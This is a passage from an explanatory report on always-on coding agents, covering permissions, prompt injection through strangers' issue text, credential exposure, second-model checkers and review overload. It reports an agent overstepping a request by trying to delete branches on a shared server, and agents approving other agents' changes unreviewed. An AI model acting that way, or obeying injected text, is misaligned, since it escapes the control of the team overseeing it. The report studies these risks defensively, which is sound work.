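The sample is also small. Each set-up had five runs of about 20 requests, or about 100 tasks, so the 95th percentile depends on roughly the five slowest. Super-Agent's slowest tasks took only about a quarter longer than its typical ones, which suggests that the simulated tasks were similar in size. Real tasks vary far more, from changing a label to a migration that takes weeks.

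Super-Agent used more tokens than the single session, which the team describes as a tradeoff for faster and steadier work. As a hypothetical example, suppose the router's overview of all tasks is 50,000 tokens long. If the router rereads it for each of 300 messages, it reads 15 million tokens, not counting those the workers use. Fixed filters, subscriptions and batches reduce how often the router rereads the overview.

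The team calls its results preliminary because it used synthetic messages in a simplified environment and didn't assess code quality. The experiment also didn't measure human attention, which the design is supposed to save, or test whether a developer who can follow five ordinary sessions could follow 20 tasks through Super-Agent. The router can keep track of the tasks and switch between them, but if each of the 20 ends in a pull request that takes 10 minutes to review, the developer still has more than three hours of reviewing to do.

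Some industry experts thought DeepSeek was moving in the right direction but doubted that the proposal improved much on existing systems, according to The News International's *DeepSeek releases proactive coding agent prototype*. The doubt is reasonable because Cursor had released its coordinator agent a month earlier, though Cursor hasn't described how its product works in as much detail. Rhea, who tried the prototype, found clear gaps in its permission controls and in how people could step in.

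### A resident agent or a fresh session for each event

Claude Code routines and Cursor's automations normally start a new run for each event. Super-Agent instead opens a separate session for each task, and its router keeps running between tasks. The difference matters when several events concern the same task.

| What happens | Fresh session for each event | Super-Agent's design |
|---|---|---|
| A developer pushes twice within a minute | Two sessions start, and neither knows about the other | Both events can go to the worker that has subscribed to the pull request |
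| A reviewer comments the next day | A new session has to work out the history from the pull request | The same worker continues |
| One run crashes | The other runs carry on | The other workers carry on, but if the router crashes, new requests have to wait |

A subscribed worker is also less likely to finish a repair that is no longer needed. In the earlier example of a stale trigger, the agent proposed its repair 11 minutes after the developer had pushed one. A worker that received the developer's push as an event could stop when it read the event. With the ordinary loop, it might not do so until its current tool call had finished, so it would benefit from the non-blocking loop, which is off by default.

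A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so an agent can use earlier information only if its harness stores it as text and gives it to the model again. A fresh session gets the saved prompt, the event and the repository, and in Cursor's case the notes file from earlier runs. Super-Agent can draw on much more, including messages, threads and the records of earlier workers.

The model can't read all of that every time, because its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, is limited. The system chooses what to include using a method the team calls Inline & Spill. It puts information the agent will probably need soon directly into the context and leaves the rest outside, where the model can look it up. To help the model find older information, the system links each trigger to its thread and to the worker session that handled it. The model can follow these links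 from one record to the next, which the team calls Chain of Recall.

Suppose a team decided in May to keep gift-card codes case-sensitive, because an outside company issues them, and discussed this only in the chat. In July, a tester reports that gift cards reject lower-case codes. An agent that starts a fresh session from the tester's message would probably change the code to accept them, unless its notes include the reason not to. Super-Agent could find the May discussion and leave the code alone, but the tester's message starts a new thread with no link to the old one, so the model would have to search for an earlier decision without any sign that one exists. The DeepSeek team says that memory over months is still an open problem. A comment in the code explaining the decision would help either kind of agent, as well as the next developer.

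Forgetting limits how far a mistake can spread. If a fresh session misreads a message and concludes that the discount codes are supposed to be case-sensitive, the mistake normally ends with that session, unless the agent writes it in its notes. If Super-Agent's router draws the same conclusion, it may pass it on to later workers or dismiss every new report of the bug. Under the silent-repair rule, the only sign the team would see is that the fixes never come. Correcting the mistake could also take more work than deleting a line from a notes file, because it might be in the router's context and in the records of every worker the router misinformed.

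## What the agent may do, and in whose name

An always-on agent's permissions limit the harm it can do when it misunderstands a message. If it can only comment, it will leave an unhelpful comment, but if it can deploy code, it might break the checkout page for every customer.

### What a prompt settles in advance

A developer who tells an agent to "make the shop accept discount codes in lower case" also limits what it should do. An agent that starts rewriting the tax calculation has clearly strayed from the task. The request comes from a known person, who is allowed to change that code and can answer questions about it. The developer also chose when to make the request, probably knowing that nobody was about to release a new version.

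A team that writes a standing rule has to decide what the agent may do, who may ask for it and when, before it knows about any particular bug. "Fix bugs reported in the support channel" covers only the task, and only loosely. It doesn't specify which code the agent may change, whether a visiting contractor's message counts, or what happens the day before a big sale, when the team has agreed to leave the checkout page alone. A better rule might let the agent fix input errors on the checkout page if a member of the support team reports them and no release freeze is in force. But an input error might originate in the payment code, which this rule doesn't cover.

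Permission given in a prompt normally ends with the task, but a standing rule stays in force until someone changes it. A rule that a developer wrote for one quiet month may still start runs after that developer has left the team.

A session also lets people put off some decisions about what the agent may do. Many coding agents ask before they run a risky command, and the developer can say no. When an agent starts work on its own at 3 a.m., there may be nobody to ask, so the team has to allow or forbid each kind of action beforehand.

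### From reading to deploying

The table lists eight common permissions, roughly in order of consequence. The defaults are examples, because products differ and teams can change most of them.

| Action | How to undo it | What may remain | Example of a default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Impossible | The agent may repeat what it read | Claude Code routines get the repositories listed at set-up |
| Comment | Edit or delete it | People have already read it | Super-Agent replies in the thread where the request came in |
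| Open an issue | Close it | Time that people spent on it | Cursor's bug-triage agent uses a tracker connection that the team sets up |
| Push to a branch | Delete the branch | Copies of the code, and anything CI did with it | Claude Code uses branches that start with "claude/" |
| Open a pull request | Close it | Time that reviewers spent on it | On for Cursor automations that work in a repository |
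| Approve | Withdraw the approval before the merge | A merge that relied on it | Off for GitHub Actions workflows unless an administrator allows it |
| Merge | Merge another change that reverses it | Later work that depends on it | People merge Super-Agent's pull requests |
| Deploy | Restore the previous version | Charges, emails and lost data | Depends on the team's release system |

Restoring an earlier version of a program doesn't reverse what the program did while the newer version was running. Suppose the agent's fix makes the shop accept lower-case discount codes but also expired ones. The team notices after two hours and restores the old version in five minutes, but it still has to decide whether to honour two hours of orders at the wrong price.

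Some of these actions can set off others. GitHub's auto-merge option merges a pull request as soon as it has the required approvals and has passed its checks. If a developer has turned this on, an agent that gives the last approval in effect merges the change. Many teams also deploy every merged change automatically, so the same approval could release new code to customers within minutes. Before a team lets an agent approve anything, it should check what an approval will trigger. Even a push to a separate branch can matter, because CI may run the new code on a machine that holds passwords.

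Read access is usually the safest permission on its own, but it becomes riskier when the agent can also post. An agent that reads the team's private chat and answers questions on a public issue page might mention a product the company hasn't announced. Deleting the comment wouldn't help much if customers had already seen it.

None of the automations that Ma describes at Cursor merges or deploys code. They post summaries, create issues, open pull requests and, in one case, approve them. Even during an outage, the responding agent gives the on-call engineers a pull request and leaves merging and deployment to them.

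### Strict about requests, or relaxed about approval

In DeepSeek's public prototype, the team decides who may give the agent work. According to Help Net Security, the agent starts when a user on the team's list asks for something or when a rule written by the team covers the case. The host, an ordinary program that runs the agent, enforces the lists and rules instead of leaving that to the model. A message, comment or quoted document therefore can't expand what the agent is allowed to do, even if it influences the model's output.

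A list like this, which names who is allowed and excludes everyone else, is called an allowlist. Suppose a developer on the list asks the agent to fix the discount codes, and a contractor who isn't on it replies "do gift cards too". By default, the agent records the contractor's message but doesn't act on it, and it treats messages from bots the same way. Even if the contractor is right, someone on the list has to repeat the request. Teams that find this too strict can let anyone in a particular chat or part of GitHub request work by mentioning the agent.

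The prototype handles merging less strictly. The host has no merge rules, and a prompt called "Delivery requirements" controls whether the agent turns on auto-merge. People do the merging unless the prompt names another account for it. But the model might misread this instruction, whereas code enforces the allowlist. A team that wants a firm limit on merging can protect the main branch on GitHub so that no change enters it without approval from particular people.

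Cursor's own set-up is less strict about approval. Its risk-rating agent approves the pull requests it rates as low-risk and picks reviewers for the others based on who has contributed before. The agent's rating therefore determines whether a person has to approve each change.

There is a reasonable case for this, because a colleague's review adds little when someone corrects a spelling mistake on a help page, and the colleague will probably approve the change after a glance anyway. But a small change can still carry a lot of risk. The discount-code fix might be only one line long, but it affects what customers pay. Cursor's agent is supposed to consider how far the effects of a mistake could spread, so it should catch this case if it works out that the line affects prices. Ma doesn't report how many pull requests the agent approves or how often its ratings are wrong.

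Ma also doesn't mention an exception for pull requests that other agents wrote. Cursor has an agent that adds missing tests every morning, and a change that only adds tests would likely be rated low-risk. One agent could choose the task and write the code, and another could approve it, before any person looked at it. If both agents run on the same model, the reviewing agent may miss the same problems as the agent that wrote the code.

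A team can combine a fixed limit with the model's judgment. It could allow the agent to approve changes only in the documentation and test folders, and let the model decide which of those still need human review. The limit would be crude, because even a corrected comment in the payment code would have to wait for a reviewer. But the agent couldn't approve a change to the payment code by underestimating its risk.

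### Whose name is on the change

GitHub records which account opened, approved and merged each pull request. An agent can use a person's account or have its own. Claude Code routines use their creator's account, while Cursor automations can use a service account called "cursor".

An agent that acts through a person's account can make the record misleading. If a routine opens a pull request while the person who created the routine is asleep, GitHub shows her as the author. A colleague who asks her about the change six months later may find that she has never read it. The account may also give the agent access that she needs for her job but the agent doesn't need for its task.

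If the agent has its own account, people can see which changes it made. The team can give that account less access than any developer has, and can shut it off without locking anyone out. But a colleague can't ask "cursor" why it made a change, so the team still needs to decide who is responsible for the agent.

The choice of account also affects who can approve the work, because GitHub doesn't let people approve pull requests that they opened themselves.

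| Who opened the pull request, according to GitHub | Can the person who asked for the work approve it? |
|---|---|
| The person who asked, as with a Claude Code routine they created | No, because GitHub treats them as the author |
| A separate account, such as Cursor's service account | Yes, unless the team has set a stricter rule |
| GitHub's Copilot coding agent | No, under a rule that GitHub announced when it launched the agent in 2025 |

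Suppose a team requires one approval for every change. If the agent uses the requester's account, a second person has to approve the pull request. If it uses its own account, the requester can approve it, and no one else needs to know about the change. GitHub's rule for Copilot prevents this. When one agent reviews another's work, GitHub will refuse the approval if both use the same account, but may count it like a colleague's if they use different accounts.

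GitHub's rule for Copilot depends on someone having asked for the work. When an agent starts the work itself, it's less clear whom the rule should bar from approving it. The support worker who complained about the discount box may not have known that an agent was reading the channel, and probably isn't allowed to approve code anyway. The developer who wrote the standing rule authorised this kind of work but hasn't seen this bug. If the agent uses a third person's account, that person may have had nothing to do with the complaint or the standing rule.

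For approvals, it makes most sense to treat whoever wrote the standing rule as the requester. That person decided the agent should do this kind of work, so someone else should review the result. This could be awkward in a small team where one person wrote all the rules, because that person could never approve the agent's pull requests. For questions about the bug, such as whether gift cards have the same problem, the support worker is the better person to ask. It would therefore help if each pull request linked to both the message that started the run and the rule that allowed it.

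Credit for a merge raises a similar problem. GitHub credits the merge to whoever turned on auto-merge, even if the merge happens hours later. According to Help Net Security, this is why DeepSeek's prototype doesn't turn on auto-merge under its own account by default. When a person merges the change instead, the history shows someone who at least decided to accept it. If the team's prompt specifies another account for merging, the history will show that account, whether or not its owner has read the code.

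### Text from strangers

If issues, support messages or error reports can start the agent, people outside the team can affect what it works on. Anyone with an account can usually open an issue on a public repository. A support channel may contain customer emails that employees have pasted in, and an error report may include whatever a customer typed into a form.

The outside text an agent reads may contain instructions. A language model receives both its assignment and the material it works on as text, and it can't always distinguish them, so it may follow an instruction in a bug report as if a developer had given it. Prompt injection exploits this weakness and can affect any agent that reads outside text, including one that a developer has just prompted to look at a web page.

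Text written by strangers is more dangerous when nobody is watching the agent that reads it. In a prompted session, the developer usually chooses what the agent reads, or at least sees it search, and can stop it if it does something strange. An always-on agent may start because of a stranger's text, which lets the stranger choose when it runs and part of its task. Nobody may see the run until someone opens the pull request the next morning, when any comments the agent posted or data it sent elsewhere will already be out.

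Teams can restrict who can start the agent with an allowlist. They can also require a maintainer to label an outsider's issue before the agent looks at it. Cursor doesn't run most pull request triggers on forks, for a similar reason. But these restrictions only check who sent the event, and that person may not have written all of the text. If a support worker on the allowlist pastes in a customer's email, the host will accept the request and the agent will read what the customer wrote.

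Anthropic marks trigger text as untrusted, which should make the model less likely to obey it. Like DeepSeek's merge prompt, though, this depends on the model following its instructions. It makes sense to assume that the model will sometimes fail, and to limit what it could do then. For example, an agent that updates documentation doesn't need the password to the customer database, and no instruction can make it reveal a password it doesn't have.

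A team can also separate reading from writing. The agent reads the outside text and the code but can't change anything. It produces a proposal, such as a comment or a set of code changes. An ordinary program then checks the proposal against fixed limits and carries it out if it is within them. For the discount-code bug, those limits might be one comment on the original issue and one pull request in the shop's repository. If a stranger's text misled the agent into proposing comments on 50 issues, the program would reject the proposal.

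In GitHub's Agentic Workflows, the agent has read-only access by default, and separate jobs make the comments and pull requests it requests. These jobs can check the number and kind of actions, but not whether a code change is a good idea. A misled agent can still propose a harmful change within its limits, so someone has to review the proposed changes.

### Laptops and passwords

The allowlist in DeepSeek's prototype controls who can give the agent work, but the workers that carry it out may have much more access than the task requires. Lebanon24's *DeepSeek تطلق وكيلاً ذكياً لمهام البرمجة*, an Arabic news report citing the project's documents, says that workers can handle files and run commands with the same access as the operating-system account they run under. Stopping messages from widening the agent's rights doesn't help much if those rights already cover everything on the computer.

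Suppose a developer's laptop holds the shop's code, a key to the live servers, a saved password for the company's cloud service and some tax documents. An agent that runs under the developer's account could probably read all of them, even if its task was to change the colour of a button. DeepSeek recommends a separate account with access only to what the agent needs, according to Lebanon24. If that account can open only the folder with the shop's code, a misled agent can still damage the code but can't read the server key.

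DeepSeek's published design makes this harder to arrange because it lets a cloud agent work on developers' own computers. Clubic reports that the team separates the agent's "brain" from its "hands", following a principle defined by Anthropic. But DeepSeek applies the principle to personal computers, which contain unfinished code and the developers' credentials, the passwords and keys that prove who they are to other services. Someone who took over the agent could use those credentials to reach systems that were never connected to it. IT之家 lists cross-device permissions among the problems the team still has to solve. A worker on one developer's laptop shouldn't be able to use files on another's just because both laptops are connected to the same agent.

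DeepSeek's team hasn't yet managed to let an agent use credentials without reading them. Other systems often do this by keeping the credentials in a separate program. When the agent asks that program to push a branch, for example, the program adds the credentials to the request and returns only the result, so the agent can't copy them into a comment or a log. The agent can still ask for a push that it shouldn't make, so the program also has to limit which requests it accepts. This arrangement is difficult on a personal laptop, where credentials may be spread across configuration files, browsers and command-line tools, and where a worker running under the developer's account can open many of them directly.

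The alternative is to run the agent on a temporary cloud machine, as Cursor's automations and Claude Code routines do. That machine holds only the code and credentials the team has given it, so it contains nobody's tax documents or personal passwords. The agent can't see work that developers haven't shared yet, but most of the tasks in this comparison don't require that work. For example, the discount-code bug is in code that customers already use, which is in the shared repository.

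## How people supervise work they did not start

A team can restrict what an agent may change, but someone still has to judge whether a change within those limits is correct and worth having. A developer who prompts an agent can do this during the session. When an always-on agent starts the work, the person judging it is often a reviewer who first learns about the bug from the pull request.

### Where a person can step in

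A developer who prompts an agent can reject its plan, refuse a single command, interrupt the run or discard the finished change. When an agent starts work on its own, people influence the work mainly when they write the standing rule and when they review the result.

| Stage | Session | Self-initiated run |
|---|---|---|
| Before the work | The developer writes the request and can reject a plan | Someone wrote a rule earlier, without seeing this bug |
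| Before each step | The developer or a second model approves the command | Fixed limits or a second model decide |
| During the work | The developer can watch and interrupt | Someone can stop the run, if they know about it |
| After the work | The developer checks the change, then a colleague reviews it | A colleague reviews it |

The last row matters because a second reader can catch mistakes the first one misses. If each reader independently catches half of the mistakes in a change, two readers would catch three-quarters of them on average.

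### How closely people watch sessions

Extra checkpoints in a session help only if developers use them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the permission prompts that Claude Code shows before it runs a command. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts.

If 97 out of 100 commands are harmless, a careful developer will approve 97 of them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. To test attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

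The testers worked in a test environment, so they had less to lose than developers working on their own code. Anthropic also published the result to support a product that replaces the prompts. But even if real developers were three times as attentive, they would still approve more than half of the dangerous commands.

Users pay more attention to plans, and reject 39% of those Claude Code presents for approval. A plan covers the whole task and arrives before any work starts, so the developer can see whether the agent has understood the request. When an agent starts work on its own, normally nobody sees a plan for the particular bug. A team could make the agent post a plan and wait for approval, but that would interrupt someone for every task, and a bug reported at night would wait until morning.

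Developers can also let the agent run and interrupt when something looks wrong. Blockchain News, reporting on an Anthropic study from February 2026, writes that new Claude Code users let the agent approve all its own steps in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may be watching the agent's work more generally instead of approving each step. But *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), The Greek Courier's repost of the study, notes that manual approval was the default, so part of the rise in automatic approval may just reflect people changing the settings to suit themselves.

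Review after a session is also patchy. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. About 80% of pull requests without detectable AI use got a formal review from a person other than the author. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with detectable AI use. This gap disappears when each contributor counts equally, which suggests that it comes from a few people who open many pull requests. The review rate fell below 30% among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators" (apparently people who run many agents at once). But this group's rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before the researchers could detect any AI use, so agents don't explain all of the difference. *On Autopilot?* (2026), which covers open-source projects more generally, also reports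 that most pull requests combining human and AI work closed without an explicit review.

People supervise coding sessions they start themselves less closely than the number of checkpoints suggests. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on paid individual and team plans skip most permission prompts by default because a second model checks the commands instead. The main advantage of a session is that someone wanted the work, could reject the plan, and still knows what the change was for when it arrives.

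### Trying out a rule in record-only mode

DeepSeek's public prototype defaults to a record-only mode for requests that aren't explicit, so it logs them without acting on them. Help Net Security reports that DeepSeek advises teams to review these records before letting the agent accept such requests automatically.

The log gives people a chance to correct a standing rule before it does harm. If it shows that the agent would have taken a joke about the discount box as a bug report, the team can rewrite the rule. But the prototype assesses requests without carrying them out, so the log shows whether the agent would choose the right tasks, not whether its fixes would work. If the log lists only the requests the agent would have accepted, it also won't show the bug reports the agent would have missed.

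A trial can easily be too short to reveal uncommon mistakes. If an agent wrongly accepts one message in 200, a team that checks its decisions on 200 messages has about a 37% chance of seeing no mistakes. The team may also miss whole situations, such as a release freeze, if they don't occur during the trial.

### Inboxes, and logs of what the agent declined

Once the agent is active, people need a way to find the few items that require a decision. Super-Agent has a web panel that lists them, according to Clubic. A developer who opens it in the morning might find two pull requests ready for review and a question about whether gift cards should accept lower-case codes, without reading the night's conversations.

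An inbox shows only what the agent, or the software around it, has classified as needing a person. If the agent wrongly decides that discount codes are meant to be case-sensitive, it has no reason to report the case sensitivity as a bug. People also need time to deal with the items in the inbox. If they clear ten a day and the agent adds 15, a backlog builds up and the urgent items become hard to find.

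A team can find some of the mistakes that never reach the inbox by reading a log of declined work. For each message, the log could record the rule that applied, what the agent decided and a short reason. This would be especially useful with DeepSeek's internal silent-repair rule, because the team could tell whether the agent ignored a message or reproduced the bug but couldn't fix it. The team would also get the steps for reproducing the bug without a message in the chat.

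Few products seem to log the times an agent stays silent. The audit by Bui and Evangelopoulos suggests that most don't treat silence as a decision, so they have nothing to record. A keyword filter would need its own log, because a message it discards never starts a run and so doesn't appear in an ordinary run history.

Someone also has to read the log. If the agent declines 280 messages a day, nobody will check them all, but a developer could read a random 20 each week. This would probably reveal a common mistake within a few weeks but miss a single urgent report. The model's written reason for declining a message may also be unreliable, since it can be plausible without matching how the model reached the decision.

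### A second model as checker

A second model can check every risky step when no person is available to do so, as in Claude Code's auto mode. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the checker reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's own explanations, which prevents the agent from persuading it to approve something. A quick first pass flags suspicious actions, and a slower second pass reasons about them and decides whether to block them.

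In the experiment with the 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the dangerous commands (89%), and the testers caught only six of those it let through. Asking a person to approve each command as well would therefore have raised the total to 943, a small gain for the attention of more than a thousand people.

The checker does worse when the agent goes too far while trying to help. Anthropic collected 52 real cases of this kind from its own staff's sessions, and an earlier version of the checker missed 17% of them, or about nine. In one of the company's examples, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" and it tried to delete branches on the shared server. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

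This weakness could matter more in runs that agents start themselves, because a standing rule such as "fix bugs reported here" could seem to authorise almost anything that fixes a bug, whereas a developer's request concerns the task at hand. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that the checker may allow risky actions when the user's intent is ambiguous. A similar problem arises in Anthropic's own system when an agent gives part of a task to a subagent. The subagent's checker sees the agent's instruction in place of a user's message, so the task looks fully authorised. Anthropic therefore also checks the instruction when the agent hands it over. A design like Super-Agent's, in which a router gives work to many workers, would need the same precaution.

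Even a perfect checker of this kind wouldn't review the code. Auto mode lets the agent edit files inside the project without the checker's approval, because people can review those edits later. The checker therefore wouldn't stop a discount-code fix that also accepts expired codes from reaching the pull request.

How often a checker blocks actions can also be misleading, because some blocks are false alarms. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, a team at the payroll company Gusto reports that about 10% of its session transcripts include a blocked action, which the article presents as evidence that the checker is useful. But in Anthropic's own tests, the checker wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. At that rate, a session with 25 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one wrong block, so false alarms alone could produce Gusto's figure.

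Other checkers look for unfinished work. AgentMon Live, a free tool from the security company Codenotary, looks for failed or outdated tests before Claude Code finishes. FOSS Force, which Codenotary sponsors, reports the company's figures from one user's two-day trial. The tool sent work back 59 times, and in 12 of those cases the agent then did substantial extra work, including finishing a deployment to the live system. The other 47 checks apparently achieved much less, but one half-finished deployment could easily cause more trouble than all of them.

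### Spending limits and stop switches

A spending limit stops an agent that keeps starting itself, like the repair loop in the earlier CI example. It's less useful for limiting ordinary work. If an agent makes 40 runs a day at about 60 cents each, which is what the model calls cost in Rhea's test of Super-Agent, the daily total is $24, so most companies would probably set a limit well above that. The time developers spend reviewing the results would cost far more, but it wouldn't count towards the limit.

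Cost also has little to do with harm, since an agent can delete a customer database for a few cents. A spending limit can also stop the agent at a bad time. During an outage, for example, a burst of alerts can use up the day's budget before anyone has found the cause.

A stop switch lets a person end the work at once, for example by turning off an automation or suspending the agent's account. A team should test what the switch stops before relying on it. Turning off a trigger prevents new runs but may leave current ones going, and stopping a router may not stop its workers. A sudden stop can also leave a task half done, such as a migration that has moved only some of the customer records.

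People can use the switch only once they know something is wrong. If an agent posts private information on a public issue at 3 a.m. and someone notices at 9, the switch prevents the next comment, but the information has already been public for six hours. Automatic stops react sooner. According to Anthropic, Claude Code ends an unattended run after the checker has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in total, whereas in a session it asks the user what to do. This stops an agent that keeps trying to do something forbidden, but not one that spends the night making bad changes that are permitted.

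### More pull requests than people can review

Even with these measures, people still have to read the code. Suppose half of the agent's 40 daily runs produce a pull request, and each pull request takes 15 minutes to review. Reviewing all 20 takes 5 hours. If the team has only 3 hours a day for this, it can review 12, leaving 8. After two working weeks, 80 are waiting, which would take 20 hours to review, and many will no longer fit the current code. The team could review all 20 every day by spending 9 minutes on each, but it would miss more mistakes.

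Better agents make the shortage worse if they simply produce more. Anthropic says business customers who use auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests, although keen users may be more likely to choose it. In the example, a 25% rise in output would increase unreviewed pull requests from 8 to 13 a day.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Pull requests opened per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, but not all of the rise was due to AI. The paper's main estimate, which allows for changes that affected everyone in the same month, is that AI use multiplied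 a developer's output by about 1.5.

The company's number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, partly because more people were contributing, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The load on each reviewer therefore doubled, and the typical pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
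| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests also grew. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 by April 2026. About 11 of the original 100 had no human review, compared with about 99 of the 310, roughly nine times as many. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many without comment.

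Most of this work probably came from sessions that developers started, since they mainly used Cursor and Claude Code, and the company's in-house agents arrived only near the end. Developers who have to prompt an agent for each piece of work can already produce more than their colleagues can review. An always-on agent removes the need to prompt, which was one of the few remaining limits on the number of pull requests.

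The company responded mainly with automated review, and He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures miss defects that nobody has noticed yet and code that works now but will be hard to change later. The company was also unusually well placed, with many new repositories and no limits on its AI budget.

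The objection to automated review is stronger for self-initiated work. When an agent waits for a prompt, a developer has at least asked for the change, even if no colleague looks at the pull request. If an always-on agent picks a bug from the chat, writes a fix and gets it through an automated reviewer, customers may be using the change before anyone on the team has thought about it. An automated reviewer might flag that the new code accepts expired discounts, but it can't check the fix against the marketing team's wish to keep discount codes case-sensitive unless someone has written that down.

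The team can also run the agent less often. In the example, 24 runs a day would produce 12 pull requests, which is as many as the team can review. It may be better to let the agent open a new pull request only when fewer than 12 are waiting, so that it slows down automatically when reviewers are on holiday.

But fewer runs mean fewer useful fixes, and something has to decide which ones to leave out. Agents aren't very good at making that choice, as Paina and colleagues' bug searches showed. Under a simple limit, spelling corrections could also fill the queue on the day the checkout page breaks, so the team would need to reserve a few places for urgent repairs.

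A limit is still the better starting point for work that nobody asked for. Nobody is waiting for most of these changes, so a delay does little harm, but an unreviewed mistake may reach customers. Automated review can then help people use their 3 hours well, for example by rejecting changes with obvious faults before a person sees them. He et al. also advise companies to decide in advance which pull requests may go through without human review, and to track which code people no longer read.

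### What guidance and law ask for

In Anthropic's published guidance for maintenance work that starts without a person, an ordinary script compares a figure, such as a website's error rate, with its average over the past 30 days. If the figure is slightly unusual, the script only logs it. If it's more unusual, the script starts Claude with read-only access to look for the cause. The agent may act only at the highest level of deviation, and then only by opening a pull request or running a procedure that people have approved in advance. With hourly readings, chance alone would trigger this level about once a month, which is one reason to limit what the agent can do.

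In Anthropic's example, an insurer releases a new version of its website at 13:52, errors rise by 14:00, and the agent starts restoring the old version at 14:02. Nobody approves that step at the time, because someone approved the procedure earlier. The agent then writes up what it found, and the person responsible for the service decides whether to fix the cause now, schedule the fix or dismiss the finding. The guidance also calls for a timestamped log of each run, finding and decision. This arrangement is sensible for a step so easy to reverse, but it is voluntary advice from a vendor.

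The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. The people overseeing such a system must be able to override and stop it, and must stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. The classification depends mainly on what a system is for, so a coding agent isn't high-risk just because it runs unattended. A company whose agent maintains hiring or credit-scoring software would have to check more carefully whether the rules apply, because the Act lists both uses as high-risk.

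## What projects report from running such agents

Reviewers' time is limited, so a project gains from an always-on agent only if enough of the work it starts is worth merging. The best evidence would come from tracking what maintainers did with pull requests that language-model agents opened unprompted. Researchers have mostly studied either unprompted pull requests from rule-based bots, or pull requests from language-model agents without recording whether anyone had asked for them. The table lists the main kinds of evidence, strongest first.

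| Evidence | Who reports it | Does it cover work nobody requested? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge rates of dependency bots | Independent researchers | Yes | The bots don't use language models |
| Merge rates of coding agents | Independent researchers | Yes, but mixed with requested work | The data don't show what started each run |
| Surveys of workflow files and project policies | Independent researchers | Partly | They show what teams set up or forbid, not the results |
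| Trial of a program-repair bot | The researchers who built it | Yes | Very few patches |
| One developer's account of his own agents | The developer | Partly | One person, and no totals |
| Companies' accounts | Vendors, and customers they chose to quote | Partly | Few figures and no failures |

### Bots that follow fixed rules

Greenkeeper, an early dependency updater, had mixed results. *Automating Dependency Updates in Practice* (He, He and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2017 study which found that projects with Greenkeeper updated their dependencies 1.6 times as often, but merged only 32% of its pull requests. Developers grew suspicious of the bot after an update broke their code, and some who got too many notifications ignored them all.

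He and colleagues then studied Dependabot in 1,823 projects. Maintainers merged 70% of its 502,752 ordinary updates, half of those within about four hours, and about 75% of its security updates. But the sample included only projects that had merged at least ten of the bot's pull requests, so it left out those that tried it briefly and gave up. Even so, 11.3% of the projects studied had dropped Dependabot for an alternative.

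In a survey of 131 developers, 31% agreed that Dependabot opened more pull requests than they could handle, and 47% disagreed. About 85% said they merged an update quickly if the tests passed and otherwise did the update by hand. This partly explains the high merge rate, because developers can learn most of what they need to know about a new library version from tests. They can't use tests to decide how a feature is supposed to behave, such as whether discount codes should be case-sensitive.

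Complaints of noise extended beyond dependency updates. The 21 practitioners interviewed for *Guidelines for Developing Bots for GitHub* (2022) described bots that opened numerous pull requests or left dozens of comments in a row. Dependabot now has a "cooldown" setting that delays and batches updates. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026) notes that this also reduces the number of pull requests maintainers have to sort through.

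Repairnator was closer to today's CI repair agents. It watched for failed tests in open-source Java projects and tried to write a fix before the developers did, using search and logic algorithms instead of a language model. *Human-competitive Patches in Automatic Program Repair with Repairnator* (Monperrus, Urli and colleagues, 2018) reports that in most of 2017 Repairnator analysed 11,523 builds with failed tests and found 15 patches that made the tests pass. None was useful, because each either came after the developer's own fix or passed the tests by coincidence.

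The bot did better in the first half of 2018. *Repairnator patches programs automatically* (Monperrus, Urli and colleagues, 2019) reports that the bot processed 6,173 failures and drafted 102 patches. Team members checked the patches and proposed 12, and maintainers merged five. In the quickest case the paper describes, a build started at 12:28 p.m. and failed, the bot had a patch by 1:18, and the developer merged it at 2:10.

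Five of the 12 posted patches were merged, which is a respectable rate but amounts to less than one merged patch for every 1,000 failures. The team posted the patches under the name of an invented junior developer, Luc Esape, because earlier research suggested that people are less willing to accept the same contribution from a bot. The merge rate would probably have been much lower if a bot had posted all 102 drafts under its own name, without a person selecting them first.

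Some maintainers asked for further changes, which Repairnator couldn't make. Language-model agents can respond to such requests, and *AIDev* (2026) gives an example of one that answers a reviewer's feedback with another commit. These agents can also work in more programming languages and take on tasks without a failing test, but their pull requests are less predictable than Dependabot's.

A project can also combine a bot with an agent. *When Should Dependency Updates Invoke Repair Agents?* (2026) considers having a bot propose each update and an agent run only if the update is likely to need repairs. It reports that easily computed signals available when the pull request opens help identify those updates.

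### Pull requests from coding agents

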